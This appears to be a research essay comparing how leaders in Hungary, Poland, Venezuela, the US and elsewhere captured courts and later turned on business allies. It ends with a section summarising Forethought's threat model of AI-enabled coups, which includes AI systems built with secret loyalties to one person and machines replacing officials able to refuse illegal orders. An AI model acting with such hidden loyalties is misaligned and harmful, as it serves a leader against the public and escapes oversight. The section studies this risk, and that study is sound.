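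In his second term, Trump used his office against people who had opposed him. In March and April 2025, he signed orders against law firms that had represented his opponents or employed people who had investigated him. The orders suspended lawyers' security clearances, threatened their clients' federal contracts and restricted their access to government buildings. Four firms sued, and four judges ruled for them, but the rulings protected only those firms. Nine others decided a deal with the White House was safer and together promised hundreds of millions of dollars in free legal work, according to CBS News' *Justice Department moves to drop defense of Trump's executive orders*. The Justice Department said in March 2026 that it would abandon its appeals, but by May its lawyers were defending the orders again, as Associated Press' *Law firms urge appeals court to keep blocking Trump’s sanctions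 against them* (2026) reported.

Trump also wanted prosecutions. In September 2025 he publicly demanded that Attorney General Pam Bondi act against James Comey, the FBI director he had dismissed in 2017, and Letitia James, the New York attorney general who had sued him for fraud. The chief federal prosecutor in eastern Virginia had doubted the evidence and left under pressure. Bondi replaced him with Lindsey Halligan, Trump's former personal lawyer, who had never prosecuted a case. Within weeks Halligan obtained indictments charging Comey with lying to Congress and James with bank fraud. Both denied the charges.

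Judge Cameron Currie dismissed the two cases that November because Halligan's appointment was unlawful and she alone had presented them to the grand juries. Law & Crime's *DOJ refuses to take 'strong medicine,' slams 'paperwork mistake' ends of Comey* describes a brief in which the Justice Department calls the problem with her appointment a "paperwork mistake" and says any government lawyer could have obtained the indictments. That may be true, but the department had needed to find someone willing to seek them. In December, two other grand juries declined to re-indict James.

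An appeals court heard the department's case on 15 September 2026. Two of the three judges seemed to agree with Currie, according to Foretek's *4th Circ. Appears Split On Reviving Comey, James Indictments* (2026). If the department loses, the first Comey case could be over for good, because the limitation period for charges over his testimony expired five days after the indictment. But no court had yet decided whether the prosecutions were vindictive, according to The Straits Times' *US appeals court to hear DOJ bid to revive cases* (2026). Comey also faces a second case, over a photograph of seashells that prosecutors call a threat against Trump.

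In August another appeals court found that the prosecutor in northern New York who had subpoenaed James was serving unlawfully, as CBS News' *Appeals court says federal prosecutor who subpoenaed Letitia James was unlawfully appointed* (2026) reported. In October a judge ruled that the department had illegally fired Comey's daughter Maurene, a Manhattan prosecutor with outstanding reviews. CBS News' *Maurene Comey, James Comey's daughter, was unlawfully fired, judge rules* says the judge awarded her back pay up to the date she took another job. Like András Baka in Hungary, she won a ruling and money but did not get her old job back.

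Trump's largest defeat was over tariffs. On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled six to three that a 1977 law on economic emergencies did not let him impose them. Two of the three justices he had appointed joined the majority. He announced new tariffs under a different law the same day.

The Supreme Court has more often helped him. In June 2025 it ruled that federal judges could generally block a policy only for the people who had sued, not for the whole country. Opponents can still bring class actions, but these take more work and must meet stricter conditions. By the end of 2025 the administration had won, at least in part, roughly four-fifths of the emergency applications the Court had decided. Such orders are temporary, but they can keep an official out of office until his term ends. Law360's *The Year Donald Trump Won Big At The High Court* says the following term significantly expanded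 presidential authority. That term included the decision that let Trump dismiss the heads of regulators.

Winning in court also does not guarantee that officials will comply. In July 2025 the *Washington Post* reported that plaintiffs or judges had accused officials of defying or frustrating the courts in 57 of 165 lawsuits in which judges had ruled against the administration, about 35 percent. The count is of accusations rather than court findings, and it includes delays as well as refusals. In January 2026, however, the chief federal judge in Minnesota listed 96 orders that he said the immigration service had violated in 74 cases that month.

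A presidential ally who has broken the law has little to fear from most of these rulings, because American judges can stop a prosecution, as Currie did, but cannot start one. Brazil's Supreme Court could hold Bolsonaro to account partly because it had opened an inquiry itself, which is the step its critics object to most.

### What the courts relied on

Courts in all three countries had some outside support, but the kinds differed:

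| Support | Israel | Brazil | United States | Hungary, Poland and Venezuela |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top judges chosen under several governments | Yes | Yes; Bolsonaro chose 2 of 11 | Yes; Trump chose 3 of 9 | At first, but lost in all three |
| Judges help choose the top court | Yes, before the 2025 law | No | No | No |
| Strong states or provinces | No | Some | Yes | No; Venezuela is federal in name |
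| Divided elite | Defense minister, reservists | Army and air force chiefs | State Republicans in 2020 | Briefly in Poland and Venezuela |
| Mass protest | Very large | Large in 2025 | Large | Large in Poland and Venezuela |

Staggered appointment is the clearest protection that the three resisting courts have in common. It also protected Italy's court from Berlusconi. Chávez and Orbán removed this protection by adding seats, and PiS did so by refusing to recognize judges elected by the previous parliament. Bolsonaro's allies talked about enlarging Brazil's Supreme Court, but he lacked the votes in Congress.

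Judges' control over appointments seems less important, since the Brazilian and American courts resisted without it. A government can also end that control by passing a law, as PiS did for Poland's ordinary courts. In Israel, though, the judges' veto helped keep Netanyahu's coalition from filling the Court with its own candidates, which is presumably why the coalition worked so hard to end the veto.

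Federalism mattered most in the United States, where states run elections and employ prosecutors whom the president cannot dismiss. Israel has no equivalent. In both Israel and Brazil, the leader's own side was not as united as he needed it to be. If Brazil's army had followed Bolsonaro, a Supreme Court judgment would probably not have stopped him. In Poland, by contrast, President Duda's break with PiS lasted only five months.

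Protest alone explains little about why courts survive, because Poles marched in large numbers and lost. Israeli protesters could also threaten the economy and the air force's readiness, and Netanyahu suspended his plan when the general strike began. They might still have failed if his coalition had been as united as PiS. These six countries were chosen because their courts clearly resisted or clearly fell, so they cannot show how often a court with the same support falls.

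A government's time in office may matter as much as any of the supports. Staggered terms protect a court only until enough of its judges have left. PiS governed Poland for eight years, which was long enough for that to happen, but Bolsonaro lost re-election in Brazil after four.

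## Business allies whom rulers later prosecuted or dispossessed

A leader's business allies can do without independent judges only as long as he stays friendly. If no court can bind him, they can't hold him to a promise to leave their companies alone. Lajos Simicska, who had managed the money of Viktor Orbán's party, lost his business empire in the three years after the two men fell out. Allies may overlook this risk because the courts that resisted leaders in Israel, Brazil and the United States mostly protected those leaders' opponents.

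### Why the promise is not credible

A promise is credible if the person who made it will still want to keep it later, or if someone else can force him to. In a country with independent courts, a company can sue for damages if the government breaks a contract. Svolik argues in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* that dictatorships have no independent authority to enforce a ruler's agreements with his allies, so the allies can effectively deter him from breaking them only by threatening to replace him.

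Boix and Svolik (2009) model this problem in *The Foundations of Limited Authoritarian Government*. A ruler too weak to govern alone recruits allies by promising them a share of the benefits of power. Once he has their support, he would rather keep that share for himself. An outside enforcer would hold him to his promise, but neither side wants one, because it would also limit the power they intend to monopolize.

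The allies can rebel, but each has to guess what the others will do. Suppose that the ruler pays a loyal ally b, that a rival offers θ, and that the ruler punishes failed rebels by r. The rebellion succeeds if more than a share q of the allies join it. An ally on the verge of rebelling has no idea how many others will join, so he puts the chance of failure at q. Staying loyal is then worth q · b to him, because loyal allies get nothing if the rival wins, while rebelling is worth θ − q · r. He rebels if

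θ > q · (b + r)

Say that a rebellion needs half the allies, the promised payment is 10 and the punishment is 20:

- The ruler pays: 0.5 × (10 + 20) = 15.
- The ruler cheats: 0.5 × (0 + 20) = 10.

A rival who offers 12 can bring down a ruler who cheats but not one who pays, so the ruler has a reason to keep his word. The model contains no courts, but a ruler who captures the prosecutors and judges can punish disloyalty more harshly. If r rises to 40, a rival must offer 20 to bring down a ruler who cheats, so the ruler can cheat without fear of the rival who offers 12.

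Parties, councils and legislatures can help allies see whether the ruler is cheating, but Boix and Svolik find that these institutions work only while the threat of rebellion is credible. Meng, Paine and Powell (2023) also argue that a deal to share power needs a way to enforce it as well as a division of the spoils. Boix and Svolik's model is less useful for understanding a ruler who cheats one ally at a time, because he can give the victim's contracts to the others, who then have a reason not to object.

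In *Dictators and Their Viziers*, Egorov and Sonin study how a ruler chooses his closest adviser, the vizier. A well-informed vizier is riskier to keep because he can better tell which plotters are likely to succeed, so a weak ruler may prefer a mediocre but loyal one. The ruler would also do better if he could commit to punishing failed plotters with something less than death, but he cannot. In The Moscow Times' *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (2013), one of the two economists later called this a "toy model", good for a rough idea but not for precise forecasts.

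### Simicska and Mészáros

Simicska had known Orbán since school. He ran Fidesz's finances in the 1990s and briefly headed the tax authority under Orbán's first government. His newspaper *Magyar Nemzet* and television channel Hír TV supported the party while it was in opposition. After 2010 his construction company, Közgép, became one of the largest winners of public contracts, and his outlets and billboard companies earned a lot from state advertising.

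Orbán began to reduce his dependence on Simicska after the 2014 election, and the government planned an advertising tax that would hurt Simicska's media. On 6 February 2015 several of Simicska's top editors and managers resigned. Simicska called them traitors and insulted Orbán obscenely in a series of interviews.

Közgép soon stopped winning large state contracts, and state advertising moved to new outlets loyal to Orbán. The economists Ádám Szeidl and Ferenc Szucs studied Hungarian advertising data and found that the state allocated advertising according to political ties in ways that market factors could not explain. Simicska rented billboards cheaply to Jobbik, then the strongest opposition party, and in 2017 parliament restricted such political posters.

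Fidesz won again in April 2018, and Simicska closed *Magyar Nemzet* within days. That summer he sold his remaining media and construction interests to his business partner Zsolt Nyerges, and Hír TV almost immediately went back to supporting the government. The present *Magyar Nemzet* is a pro-Fidesz paper that took over the name in 2019.

Orbán did this without having Simicska prosecuted. Independent courts could have protected Simicska from an unlawful ban or seizure, but his companies had no legal right to win new government contracts. His wealth depended so heavily on public money that losing the government's favor was enough.

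Lőrinc Mészáros, a former gas fitter and a childhood friend of Orbán, took Simicska's place. His wealth has risen sharply since 2015, according to IntelliNews' *Hungary's Meszaros Group denies TV2 sale reports*, and Daily News Hungary's *Grand acquisition* says he made more than 95 percent of it under Orbán. Mészáros once credited God, luck and Viktor Orbán. He fits the role of loyal vizier because he had no following or fortune of his own that could threaten anyone.

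Mészáros also gained from another ally's fall. Zoltán Spéder, a banker, had helped the government merge Hungary's savings cooperatives but lost its favor in 2016 and sold his main holdings. The cooperatives later became part of MBH Bank, which Mészáros controls. Daily News Hungary, citing an analysis by Válasz Online, reports that the bank was built mostly with public money.

Mészáros kept Orbán's favor to the end, so his losses began when Orbán began to lose support. Euronews (2026) reported that after a March 2026 poll gave Tisza a 23-point lead, investors sold shares in Mészáros's company Opus Global and in 4iG, another company with close government ties. In April he wrote to Péter Magyar, and his group denied that it was selling the television channel TV2, according to CEETV. *Life after Orban* (Szakacs and Kahn) describes how shares in Opus and MBH had fallen sharply by August while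 the Budapest market as a whole rose.

A fund associated with Mészáros has also repaid the state nearly 2.3 billion forints (€6.3 million), XpatLoop's *Private Fund Associated with Hungarian Oligarch Returns Billions to Central Budget* (2026) reports. The repayment followed an inquiry into the Orbán government's purchase of three companies in the electronic toll system for 64.5 billion forints. The fund had owned two of them. Pester Lloyd's *Mészáros Lőrinc verkauft V-Híd an österreichische PORR* (2026) reports that Mészáros agreed in October to sell his main construction company to the Austrian group PORR.

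But he is far from ruined. Népszava's *Nőtt Mészáros Lőrinc részesedése az OPUS GLOBAL Nyrt.-ben* (2026) reports that he raised his voting share in Opus from 24.65 to 25.71 percent that same month, and that the company made 16.3 billion forints in profit in the first half of the year. MBH Bank lost 23.8 billion forints over the same period, though Népszava's *Matolcsy Ádám újra megjelent az MBH tulajdonosi körében* (2026) attributes the loss mainly to bank taxes that Orbán had raised.

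Some of Orbán's other business allies are in more trouble. Police investigating embezzlement and money laundering froze accounts of companies owned by Gyula Balásy, who designed Orbán's publicity campaigns. Balásy denies wrongdoing and had already offered his companies to the state. They won about $960 million in state contracts in 2019–2021 alone, according to a Transparency International figure cited by the Ukrainian magazine Focus.

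A court jailed the property investor Dániel Jellinek for a month in September, in a bribery case involving the state bus company. His company denies that he committed a crime, according to Világgazdaság's *Volánbusz-botrány* (2026). He is now under house arrest, the Bulgarian newspaper Standart reports. It cites sources quoted by the investigative outlet VSquare, who say he is offering information about deals from the Orbán years in return for leniency. If that is true, Orbán's other allies have to worry about what Jellinek knows, and they can't count on Orbán to keep him quiet.

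Long contracts have not protected these businesses either. Prime, a Russian state news agency, reports that in November the government and a company whose owners had been close to Orbán agreed to end a 35-year motorway concession under which the state still owed €56 billion. The builder Bayer Construct sought protection from its creditors after Magyar's government abandoned a 300-billion-forint office project in Budapest. Adevărul's *Peter Magyar, mesaj dur pentru un milionar născut în România* reports that a state-owned administrator will have to approve any new debts for the company.

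### Russia: from the oligarchs to the gold mines

Vladimir Gusinsky and Boris Berezovsky used their television channels to help re-elect President Boris Yeltsin in 1996. In the 1999 parliamentary campaign, Gusinsky's NTV favored Vladimir Putin's rivals, while Berezovsky's ORT attacked them. Berezovsky also helped create the party that supported Putin, so his case is better evidence of how Putin treated an ally.

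Police arrested Gusinsky in June 2000, a month after Putin's inauguration, and released him three days later. In July he agreed to sell his media company to Gazprom, the state-controlled gas company. The press minister signed an annex to the contract promising to end the criminal case. Once abroad, Gusinsky said he had signed under duress. Gazprom took over NTV by force in April 2001. In 2004 the European Court of Human Rights found that Russia had used his detention as a bargaining tool, but he did not get NTV back.

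Berezovsky criticized Putin's plan to weaken regional governors, and ORT, the television channel he partly owned, criticized Putin's response to the sinking of the submarine *Kursk*. Berezovsky left Russia in late 2000 and gave up his stake in the channel. Russian courts later convicted him in his absence of fraud and embezzlement. He told a London court that Roman Abramovich, a former partner, had intimidated him into selling an oil stake too cheaply. In 2012 the judge rejected the claim and found Berezovsky an unreliable witness.

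Mikhail Khodorkovsky, whom police arrested in 2003, is the most famous Russian businessman to go to prison, but he was never one of Putin's close allies. He funded opposition parties and publicly challenged Putin over corruption, so his case is evidence of how rulers treat rivals rather than allies.

Since the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, prosecutors have also taken companies from owners who never challenged Putin. They usually argue that an old privatization was illegal, or that the owner was corrupt or lived abroad. The Moscow law firm NSP valued the assets confiscated over the three years to mid-2025 at 3.9 trillion rubles, about $50 billion. The prosecutor general had earlier reported 2.4 trillion rubles. The owners included foreigners and at least one opponent, Sergei Petrov, who founded the car dealer Rolf, so neither total measures how Putin treats his allies.

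Konstantin Strukov is a clearer example. He controlled Yuzhuralzoloto, one of Russia's largest gold producers, and was a deputy speaker of the Chelyabinsk regional parliament for Putin's party, United Russia. In July 2025 a court gave his controlling stake to the state, little more than a week after prosecutors sued. The prosecutors said he had used his public office to build the business.

The accusation may be true, but Strukov had held office for many years, so the authorities could have objected much earlier. Like business owners in Venezuela, he was safe only as long as officials chose not to act.

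### Saudi Arabia and Georgia

In November 2017 Saudi Arabia's crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, detained princes, ministers and businessmen in the Ritz-Carlton hotel in Riyadh on accusations of corruption. They included Bakr bin Laden, whose family company had built palaces and mosques for earlier kings, and Waleed al-Ibrahim, the owner of the broadcaster MBC. Both had risen under those kings, and the crown prince owed them little. The government said it recovered more than 400 billion riyals ($106 billion) through settlements. It took 60 percent of MBC and more than a third of the bin Laden company. Because most cases ended without a public trial, outsiders can't tell who was corrupt.

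The Georgian businessman Giorgi Bachiashvili had managed investments for Bidzina Ivanishvili, the billionaire who founded the ruling party and is the country's most powerful man. The two fell out and disputed who owned the profits from a bitcoin venture, which Bachiashvili had financed with a loan from Ivanishvili's bank. Bachiashvili says he repaid the loan. In March 2025 a court sentenced him in his absence to 11 years in prison for misappropriating the money. By late May he was in a Georgian prison. He says agents abducted him abroad. The security service says it found him near the border. A civil court could have settled the dispute, but by then Ivanishvili led the ruling party.

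### Trump and Musk

Elon Musk's companies benefited from Donald Trump's return to power, and the Justice Department dropped its hiring case against SpaceX. In June 2025, days after leaving his post in the administration, Musk called Trump's tax and spending bill an abomination and said Trump would have lost the election without him. On 5 June Trump wrote that the easiest way to save billions was to end Musk's government subsidies and contracts. Tesla lost about $150 billion in market value that day.

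Musk said SpaceX would retire its Dragon spacecraft, which NASA depended on to send astronauts to the space station, but took this back within hours. Trump then warned of serious consequences if Musk funded Democratic campaigns. In July, when a reporter asked about deporting Musk, an American citizen born in South Africa, Trump said he would have to take a look.

Trump did much less than he threatened. Shortly before the quarrel he had withdrawn his nomination of Jared Isaacman, an associate of Musk, to lead NASA. The bill he signed in July ended the tax credit for buyers of electric cars, but Republicans had planned that anyway. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that officials reviewed SpaceX's contracts and found most of them too important to cancel. Also in July, the Pentagon gave Musk's AI company, xAI, a contract worth up to $200 million.

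Musk said he regretted some of his posts. He announced a new party but did little to build it. He and Trump shook hands in public in September, and in November Trump nominated Isaacman again.

Musk had more bargaining power than Simicska because the government could not easily replace his rockets. He could also have sued over canceled contracts, though the American government can generally end a contract for its own convenience if it pays the company's costs. If he had sued after 5 June, he would have needed a judge to rule against the administration, and earlier that year he had called for judges who did so to be impeached.

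### How often allies fall

These dramatic cases cannot show how common such falls are. Svolik provides a proper count, but only of rulers. Among 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008, and whose manner of removal is clear, regime insiders removed 205, or 68 percent. That gives rulers good reason to distrust the people around them, but it doesn't measure how likely a business ally is to lose his company.

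Lists of billionaires are not much better. *Forbes* counted a record 146 Russian billionaires in 2025, so the seizures had not destroyed the class, but the total would be the same if new favorites had replaced old ones. In Hungary, at least two prominent allies, Simicska and Spéder, lost favor during Orbán's 16 years in power, while Mészáros, Balásy and several others kept it. These cases can't support a reliable percentage, because newspapers mostly report on the biggest names and the worst quarrels.

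A better study would follow every company with ties to a ruler, and similar companies without them, for a decade. It would have to separate allies whom the ruler dropped from allies who suffered because he lost power. The fall in Opus shares in March 2026 measures only the risk that the ruler loses power. The study would probably still miss owners who quietly give up part of a company to keep the rest, so allies may lose more to stay in favor than a count of prosecutions suggests.

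An ally who helps a leader remove independent courts is therefore shielded from the law, but the courts can no longer protect him if the leader turns on him. He also finds it harder to leave, because the leader can punish him for changing sides. If the leader loses power, the ally needs fair judges to protect him from the next government. Some of Orbán's former allies may benefit from the Hungarian Constitutional Court's December ruling against Magyar's asset law. They could not have counted on a similar ruling if they had quarreled with Orbán.

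## How long capture took, and what set the pace

Until a leader has captured the courts, a judge can still convict his business allies. In six countries, capturing the highest court took from about five months in Ecuador to about nine years in Turkey.

### Two ways to date a capture

The simplest measure of how long capture took is the time from the day the leader took office to the day his appointees gained a lasting majority on the highest court that can annul laws. But appointees sometimes disobey, so the date of the last significant ruling against him is also useful, though people can disagree about which rulings were significant.

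In Poland, the Constitutional Tribunal last ruled against an important law of the Law and Justice party (PiS) in August 2016, nine months after the party formed a government. PiS's nominees gained a majority six months later, in February 2017, when they filled their eighth of the 15 seats. Capture could also be dated to December 2016, 13 months after PiS took office, when the party gained a friendly Tribunal president. A PiS ally could have stopped worrying about the Tribunal as early as March 2016, when the government first refused to publish a judgment it disliked.

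The numbers in parentheses are months since the leader or party took office. A dash means that there is no clear date.

| Country and start | Lasting majority on the top court | Last significant ruling against the ruler | Method | Votes available | Chief prosecutor | Media regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungary, May 2010 | 2013 (about 36) | Jan 2013 (31) | New nomination rule, four extra seats | Two thirds | Dec 2010 (6) | Aug 2010 (2) |
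| Poland, Nov 2015 | Feb 2017 (15) | Aug 2016 (9) | Kept out elected judges and filled their seats | Simple majority | Mar 2016 (4) | Sept 2016 (10) |
| Venezuela, Feb 1999 | Dec 2004 (70) | Aug 2002 (42) | Twelve extra seats | Narrow majority in 2004 | Dec 2000 (23) | 2003 (about 50) |
| Turkey, Mar 2003 | 2012 (about 105) | Still ruling against the state in 2023 | Six extra seats, then vacancies | Enough to call a referendum | – | – |
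| Ecuador, Jan 2007 | Mid-2007 (about 5) | Apr 2007 (3) | Congress dismissed all nine judges | No deputies of his own | July 2011 (54) | Oct 2013 (81) |
| El Salvador, June 2019 | May 2021 (23) | May 2021 (23) | Assembly dismissed all five constitutional judges | More than two thirds | May 2021 (23) | – |

The date of capture is hardest to determine for Venezuela. Hugo Chávez's supporters replaced most of the Supreme Court within a year, but in August 2002 the new judges refused to try four officers accused of taking part in the coup against him. Chávez gained a lasting majority in 2004, and in 2005 the packed court annulled the 2002 ruling.

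The chief prosecutor usually changed first. In Hungary and Poland a loyalist held that post long before the leader controlled the top court. A leader's ally who fears a criminal charge cares more about the prosecutor than about the court. Ecuador is only an apparent exception, because its previous attorney general already owed his job to an assembly that President Rafael Correa's party controlled.

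### El Salvador, Ecuador and Turkey

Nayib Bukele became president of El Salvador in June 2019 without control of the legislature. WOLA (2021), a human rights group in Washington, reports that over the next two years the Constitutional Chamber of the Supreme Court repeatedly ruled that he had exceeded his authority. The attorney general, Raúl Melara, was investigating several of Bukele's ministers for corruption, as well as reported negotiations between officials and the street gang MS-13.

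Bukele's party won the legislative election of February 2021, and the new assembly first met on 1 May. That day, with 64 of its 84 deputies in favor, it dismissed all five constitutional judges and replaced them with loyalists (Alvarado, Arauz and Lazo, *Bukele's Legislative Assembly Ousts Supreme Court Magistrates and Attorney General*). The judges ruled their dismissal unconstitutional (Webber 2021, *In El Salvador, new legislative assembly dismisses all constitutional chamber judges*), but the deputies ignored the ruling and also dismissed Attorney General Melara, alleging that he had ties to an opposition party. A UN expert quoted by the UN human rights office (OHCHR 2021) said the assembly had decided within a few hours and without minimum guarantees of due process.

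Bukele therefore spent almost all of the 23 months in the table waiting for an election. Four months after the dismissals, the new judges let him run for a second consecutive term, which most lawyers had thought the constitution prohibited.

Correa gained support in Ecuador's Congress without waiting for an election. He had run no congressional candidates in 2006, and most deputies opposed his plan for a constituent assembly. In March 2007 the electoral tribunal removed 57 deputies for obstructing the referendum on the plan, and substitutes friendlier to Correa took their seats. In April the Constitutional Tribunal ordered Congress to reinstate about 50 of those removed. The next day Congress dismissed all nine of the Constitutional Tribunal's judges.

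Recep Tayyip Erdoğan moved far more slowly in Turkey, where the Constitutional Court was a danger to him. In 2008 six of its 11 judges voted to ban his party, one fewer than the law required. Two years later voters approved a constitutional amendment that enlarged the court to 17 judges. By 2012 Abdullah Gül, a president from Erdoğan's party, and the parliament that party controlled had chosen most of the judges.

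Those judges still ruled against the government several times. In 2014 they lifted its ban on Twitter, and in 2016 they freed two journalists whom Erdoğan wanted in prison. After the failed coup of July 2016, the authorities arrested two of the judges, and the court declined to review emergency decrees. In October 2023 it ruled in favor of Can Atalay, a jailed opposition member of parliament, but he stayed in prison because another top court refused to carry out the decision. That court also asked prosecutors to investigate the constitutional judges. Rulings against the government had continued for more than a decade after Erdoğan's side gained its majority, whereas in Poland they stopped before PiS had one.

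### Why some leaders were faster

A constitutional majority made capture faster in El Salvador, but it did not always do so. PiS took 15 months without ever having one, while Fidesz took three years despite having one from its first day. Fidesz had less reason to hurry because, unlike PiS, it could amend the constitution after losing a case.

Fixed, staggered terms slow down a leader who respects them. If PiS had taken only the seats that were lawfully vacant, it would have held seven of the 15 by the October 2019 election, one short of a majority. By also taking three seats that were already validly filled, it gained a majority almost three years sooner. In Ecuador and El Salvador, the judges' terms gave no protection because the legislature cut them short.

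Ecuador and El Salvador give mixed support to the idea that weak courts fall sooner. Ecuador's Congress had already replaced the Constitutional Tribunal and the Supreme Court in 2004, so the events of 2007 had a precedent. But El Salvador's constitutional judges had ruled against presidents of several parties for a decade, and they lost their posts in one evening. That record may even have given Bukele a stronger reason to remove them.

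Popularity helped in the two fastest Latin American cases. Ecuador's Congress dismissed the judges nine days after about 82 percent of voters approved Correa's constituent assembly, and Bukele's approval rating was near 90 percent in polls. In Venezuela, the court defied Chávez in 2002, when his support had fallen, and he filled the new seats after winning a recall referendum in 2004. PiS is the exception, since it won less than 38 percent of the vote.

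Corrales puts more weight on the party system. He argues that a leader can weaken the checks on his power when his party is strong and united and the opposition is fragmented, as it was in Venezuela between 1998 and 2005. Turkey does not fit this explanation well. In 2002 the opposition was so divided that Erdoğan's party won almost two thirds of the seats with about a third of the vote, yet the party did not enlarge the Constitutional Court until 2010.

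Pressure from abroad did little to protect the top courts. The European Commission opened a rule-of-law procedure against Poland in January 2016, more than a year before PiS gained its majority on the Tribunal. EU judges later saved the jobs of many Polish Supreme Court judges but did not save the Tribunal. But Erdoğan's hope of joining the EU probably made him more careful in his early years, though fear of the Turkish army may have mattered as much.

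The table better fits a simpler explanation, that the pace depended on the method. The three quickest leaders or parties, counting Bukele from the day he gained a majority, removed sitting judges or refused to seat elected ones. The slower ones mostly added seats and waited for vacancies. This explanation is partly circular, because dismissing every judge is by definition a fast method. It also doesn't explain why Bukele thought he could get away with dismissing judges and Erdoğan, in 2003, did not. And because the courts in all six countries were captured, comparing them can't reveal which conditions would have saved one.

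### What V-Dem's scores add

V-Dem, a research project at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, covers many more countries. It asks scholars and other experts to rate aspects of each country's politics every year and combines their answers statistically. The main measure in its *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) is a liberal democracy index that runs from 0 to 1 and covers elections, civil liberties, and checks on the executive.

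The United States fell from 0.79 in 2023 to 0.57 in 2025, its lowest score since 1965. According to Nord and colleagues, a fall of this size took Viktor Orbán more than four years, Serbia's Aleksandar Vučić eight, and Erdoğan and India's Narendra Modi about a decade. They call the speed of the American decline unprecedented in modern history.

However, most of that fall happened outside the courts. In 2025 the score for judicial constraints slipped from 0.90 to 0.84, while the score for legislative constraints dropped from 0.86 to 0.61 as Congress stopped overseeing the president. By the measure in the table, Donald Trump has not captured the Supreme Court, because he chose only three of its nine justices. About a fifth of the two-year fall came in 2024, before he returned to office. But V-Dem re-scores elections only in election years, so the 2025 figure reflects the 2024 vote and excludes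 any later damage to elections.

V-Dem's court indicators would also record the six cases unevenly. Its court-packing question covers only politically motivated increases in the number of judgeships, so it includes Chávez's twelve extra seats but not the three seats PiS took, which left the Tribunal the same size. El Salvador's dismissals belong under a separate question on purges. The index of judicial constraints includes neither question. An older edition of V-Dem's documentation lists the index's five components: whether the executive respects the constitution, whether the government complies with the high court and with other courts, and how independent each of them is.

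Some of these things are hard to rate in a country with a captured court. For example, experts have to judge how often the government obeys important high court decisions it disagrees with. If the court never rules against the government, there are no such decisions, so the experts must guess.

McGee, in *Autocratic legalism*, worries that indicators can miss the practice altogether because captured courts still sit and decide cases. McGee cites V-Dem's 2021 report, which did rank Poland first and Hungary second among the countries becoming more autocratic, but by then PiS had controlled the Tribunal for about four years. The blog post *When Do Courts Resist?* criticizes V-Dem for recording attacks on courts but not how well the courts resist.

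Another objection is that the experts may simply have become more pessimistic. In 2024 the political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng examined more objective measures, such as how often governments lose elections, and found little sign of a worldwide decline in democracy over the previous decade. V-Dem's researchers replied that such measures miss subtler manipulation, the kind legalistic autocrats practice. Both points are fair, but they matter less for the United States than for the world average. Pew Research Center compared ratings from three organizations and found a notable American decline in 2025 in all three.

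### Capture and limitation periods

For an ally who has committed a crime, how long capture lasts matters more than how quickly it came. PiS governed for eight years, Correa for ten and Orbán for 16. Orbán's control of the Constitutional Court ended because he lost an election, and until then the judges gave him little trouble. Shortly before the vote, they saw no problem with public media running a Facebook page that 444's *Magyar Hang* (2026) described as effectively a Fidesz campaign publication. Only one judge, Marcel Szabó, wrote a dissent, and nine days after the election he reportedly told the Court's president, Péter Polt, to resign.

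Under the five-year limitation period for most US federal crimes, an ally who commits an offense while a loyal prosecutor is in charge is safe once the prosecutor has stayed for five more years. Two Hungarian dates show the difference, assuming a five-year period that nothing interrupts:

- **Offense in June 2023:** prosecutors could bring charges until June 2028, almost two years after Orbán's last chief prosecutor left.
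- **Offense in March 2001:** the period ended in March 2006, about two months before Polt's first term as chief prosecutor did.

Orbán lost power in 2002, so in the 2001 example the prosecutor's term protected the offender for longer than the government could. 444's *Lezárult a NER újabb fejezete* (2026) says Polt played an important part in preventing charges under the Socialists in suspicious cases from Orbán's first government. The site is highly critical of Polt, but nobody disputes the dates of his term.

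If a loyal prosecutor stays in office for D years and the limitation period is L years, offenses from his first D − L years can no longer be prosecuted when he leaves. If offenses are spread evenly over his tenure, these make up (D − L)/D of the total, or none if L is longer than D.

| Period of loyal prosecutors | Length in years | Expired under a 5-year limit | Expired under a 10-year limit |
|---|---|---|---|
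| Hungary, Dec 2010 to Aug 2026 | 15.7 | 68% | 36% |
| Poland, Mar 2016 to Jan 2024 | 7.8 | 36% | None |
| One US presidential term | 4 | None | None |

The percentages are illustrative, because real limitation periods vary by offense and Polish law can suspend them. New prosecutors also need time to build a case, so people are often safe from prosecution for offenses whose limitation period has nearly run out. But an ally can't know in advance how long a leader will stay in power. An executive who broke the law in Hungary in 2011 couldn't tell whether Orbán would stay for four years or 16.

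Some countries have no limitation period for the offenses that matter most. Ecuador's 2008 constitution, which Correa promoted, abolished it for bribery and embezzlement by officials and for private people who take part. Correa left office in 2017 and soon fell out with his successor. In 2018 a new oversight council dismissed the constitutional judges from his time in office. In April 2020 a court sentenced him in his absence to eight years in prison for a bribery scheme that ran from 2012 to 2016. It gave the same sentence to several business executives who had paid bribes for public contracts. Correa lives in Belgium and calls the case political persecution.

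## What AI insiders allied with a political leader could expect

An AI insider is an executive or senior employee of a frontier AI company who has unusual access to its systems. Such a person might be more useful to a leader than the executives who paid bribes in Rafael Correa's Ecuador. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that a few people with exclusive access to very advanced AI could help a head of state seize power, even in an established democracy.

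### How AI could help a leader take power

Forethought, a research group, describes three dangers from AI that outperforms the best human experts at tasks such as political strategy, persuasion and hacking. AI systems that replace soldiers and officials could be loyal to one person, a company's leaders could build systems that secretly serve them, and a few executives or officials could keep the strongest systems for themselves.

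Exclusive access is the closest of these to autocratic legalism. A leader who had it could ask the AI system to plan his election campaigns, find loopholes in the constitution and work out how to remove checks on his power with a plausible excuse for each step. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a head of state puts all frontier AI development under a new agency, citing national security. He then wins landslide elections, selectively takes opponents to court and finally dissolves the legislature.

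Forethought focuses on the ability of soldiers and officials to refuse illegal orders, and puts little weight on the fear of prosecution. A leader could replace those soldiers and officials with obedient machines, removing that check without changing any law. Forethought also warns that some dangerous acts, such as building a secret loyalty into an AI system, may not be illegal.

Governments also have legal powers that they rarely use because they lack staff. Cheap AI labor would let a leader use those powers against his opponents. With enough AI inspectors, Venezuela's government could have used its broad price law of 2014 to find a violation at any company it chose.

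### Reasons for doubt

In episode 46 of AXRP, a podcast on AI safety, Davidson said a leader with exclusive access would most likely use it to get loyal AI systems into the army and the government. He said it was "a lot less clear" whether the leader could succeed without them.

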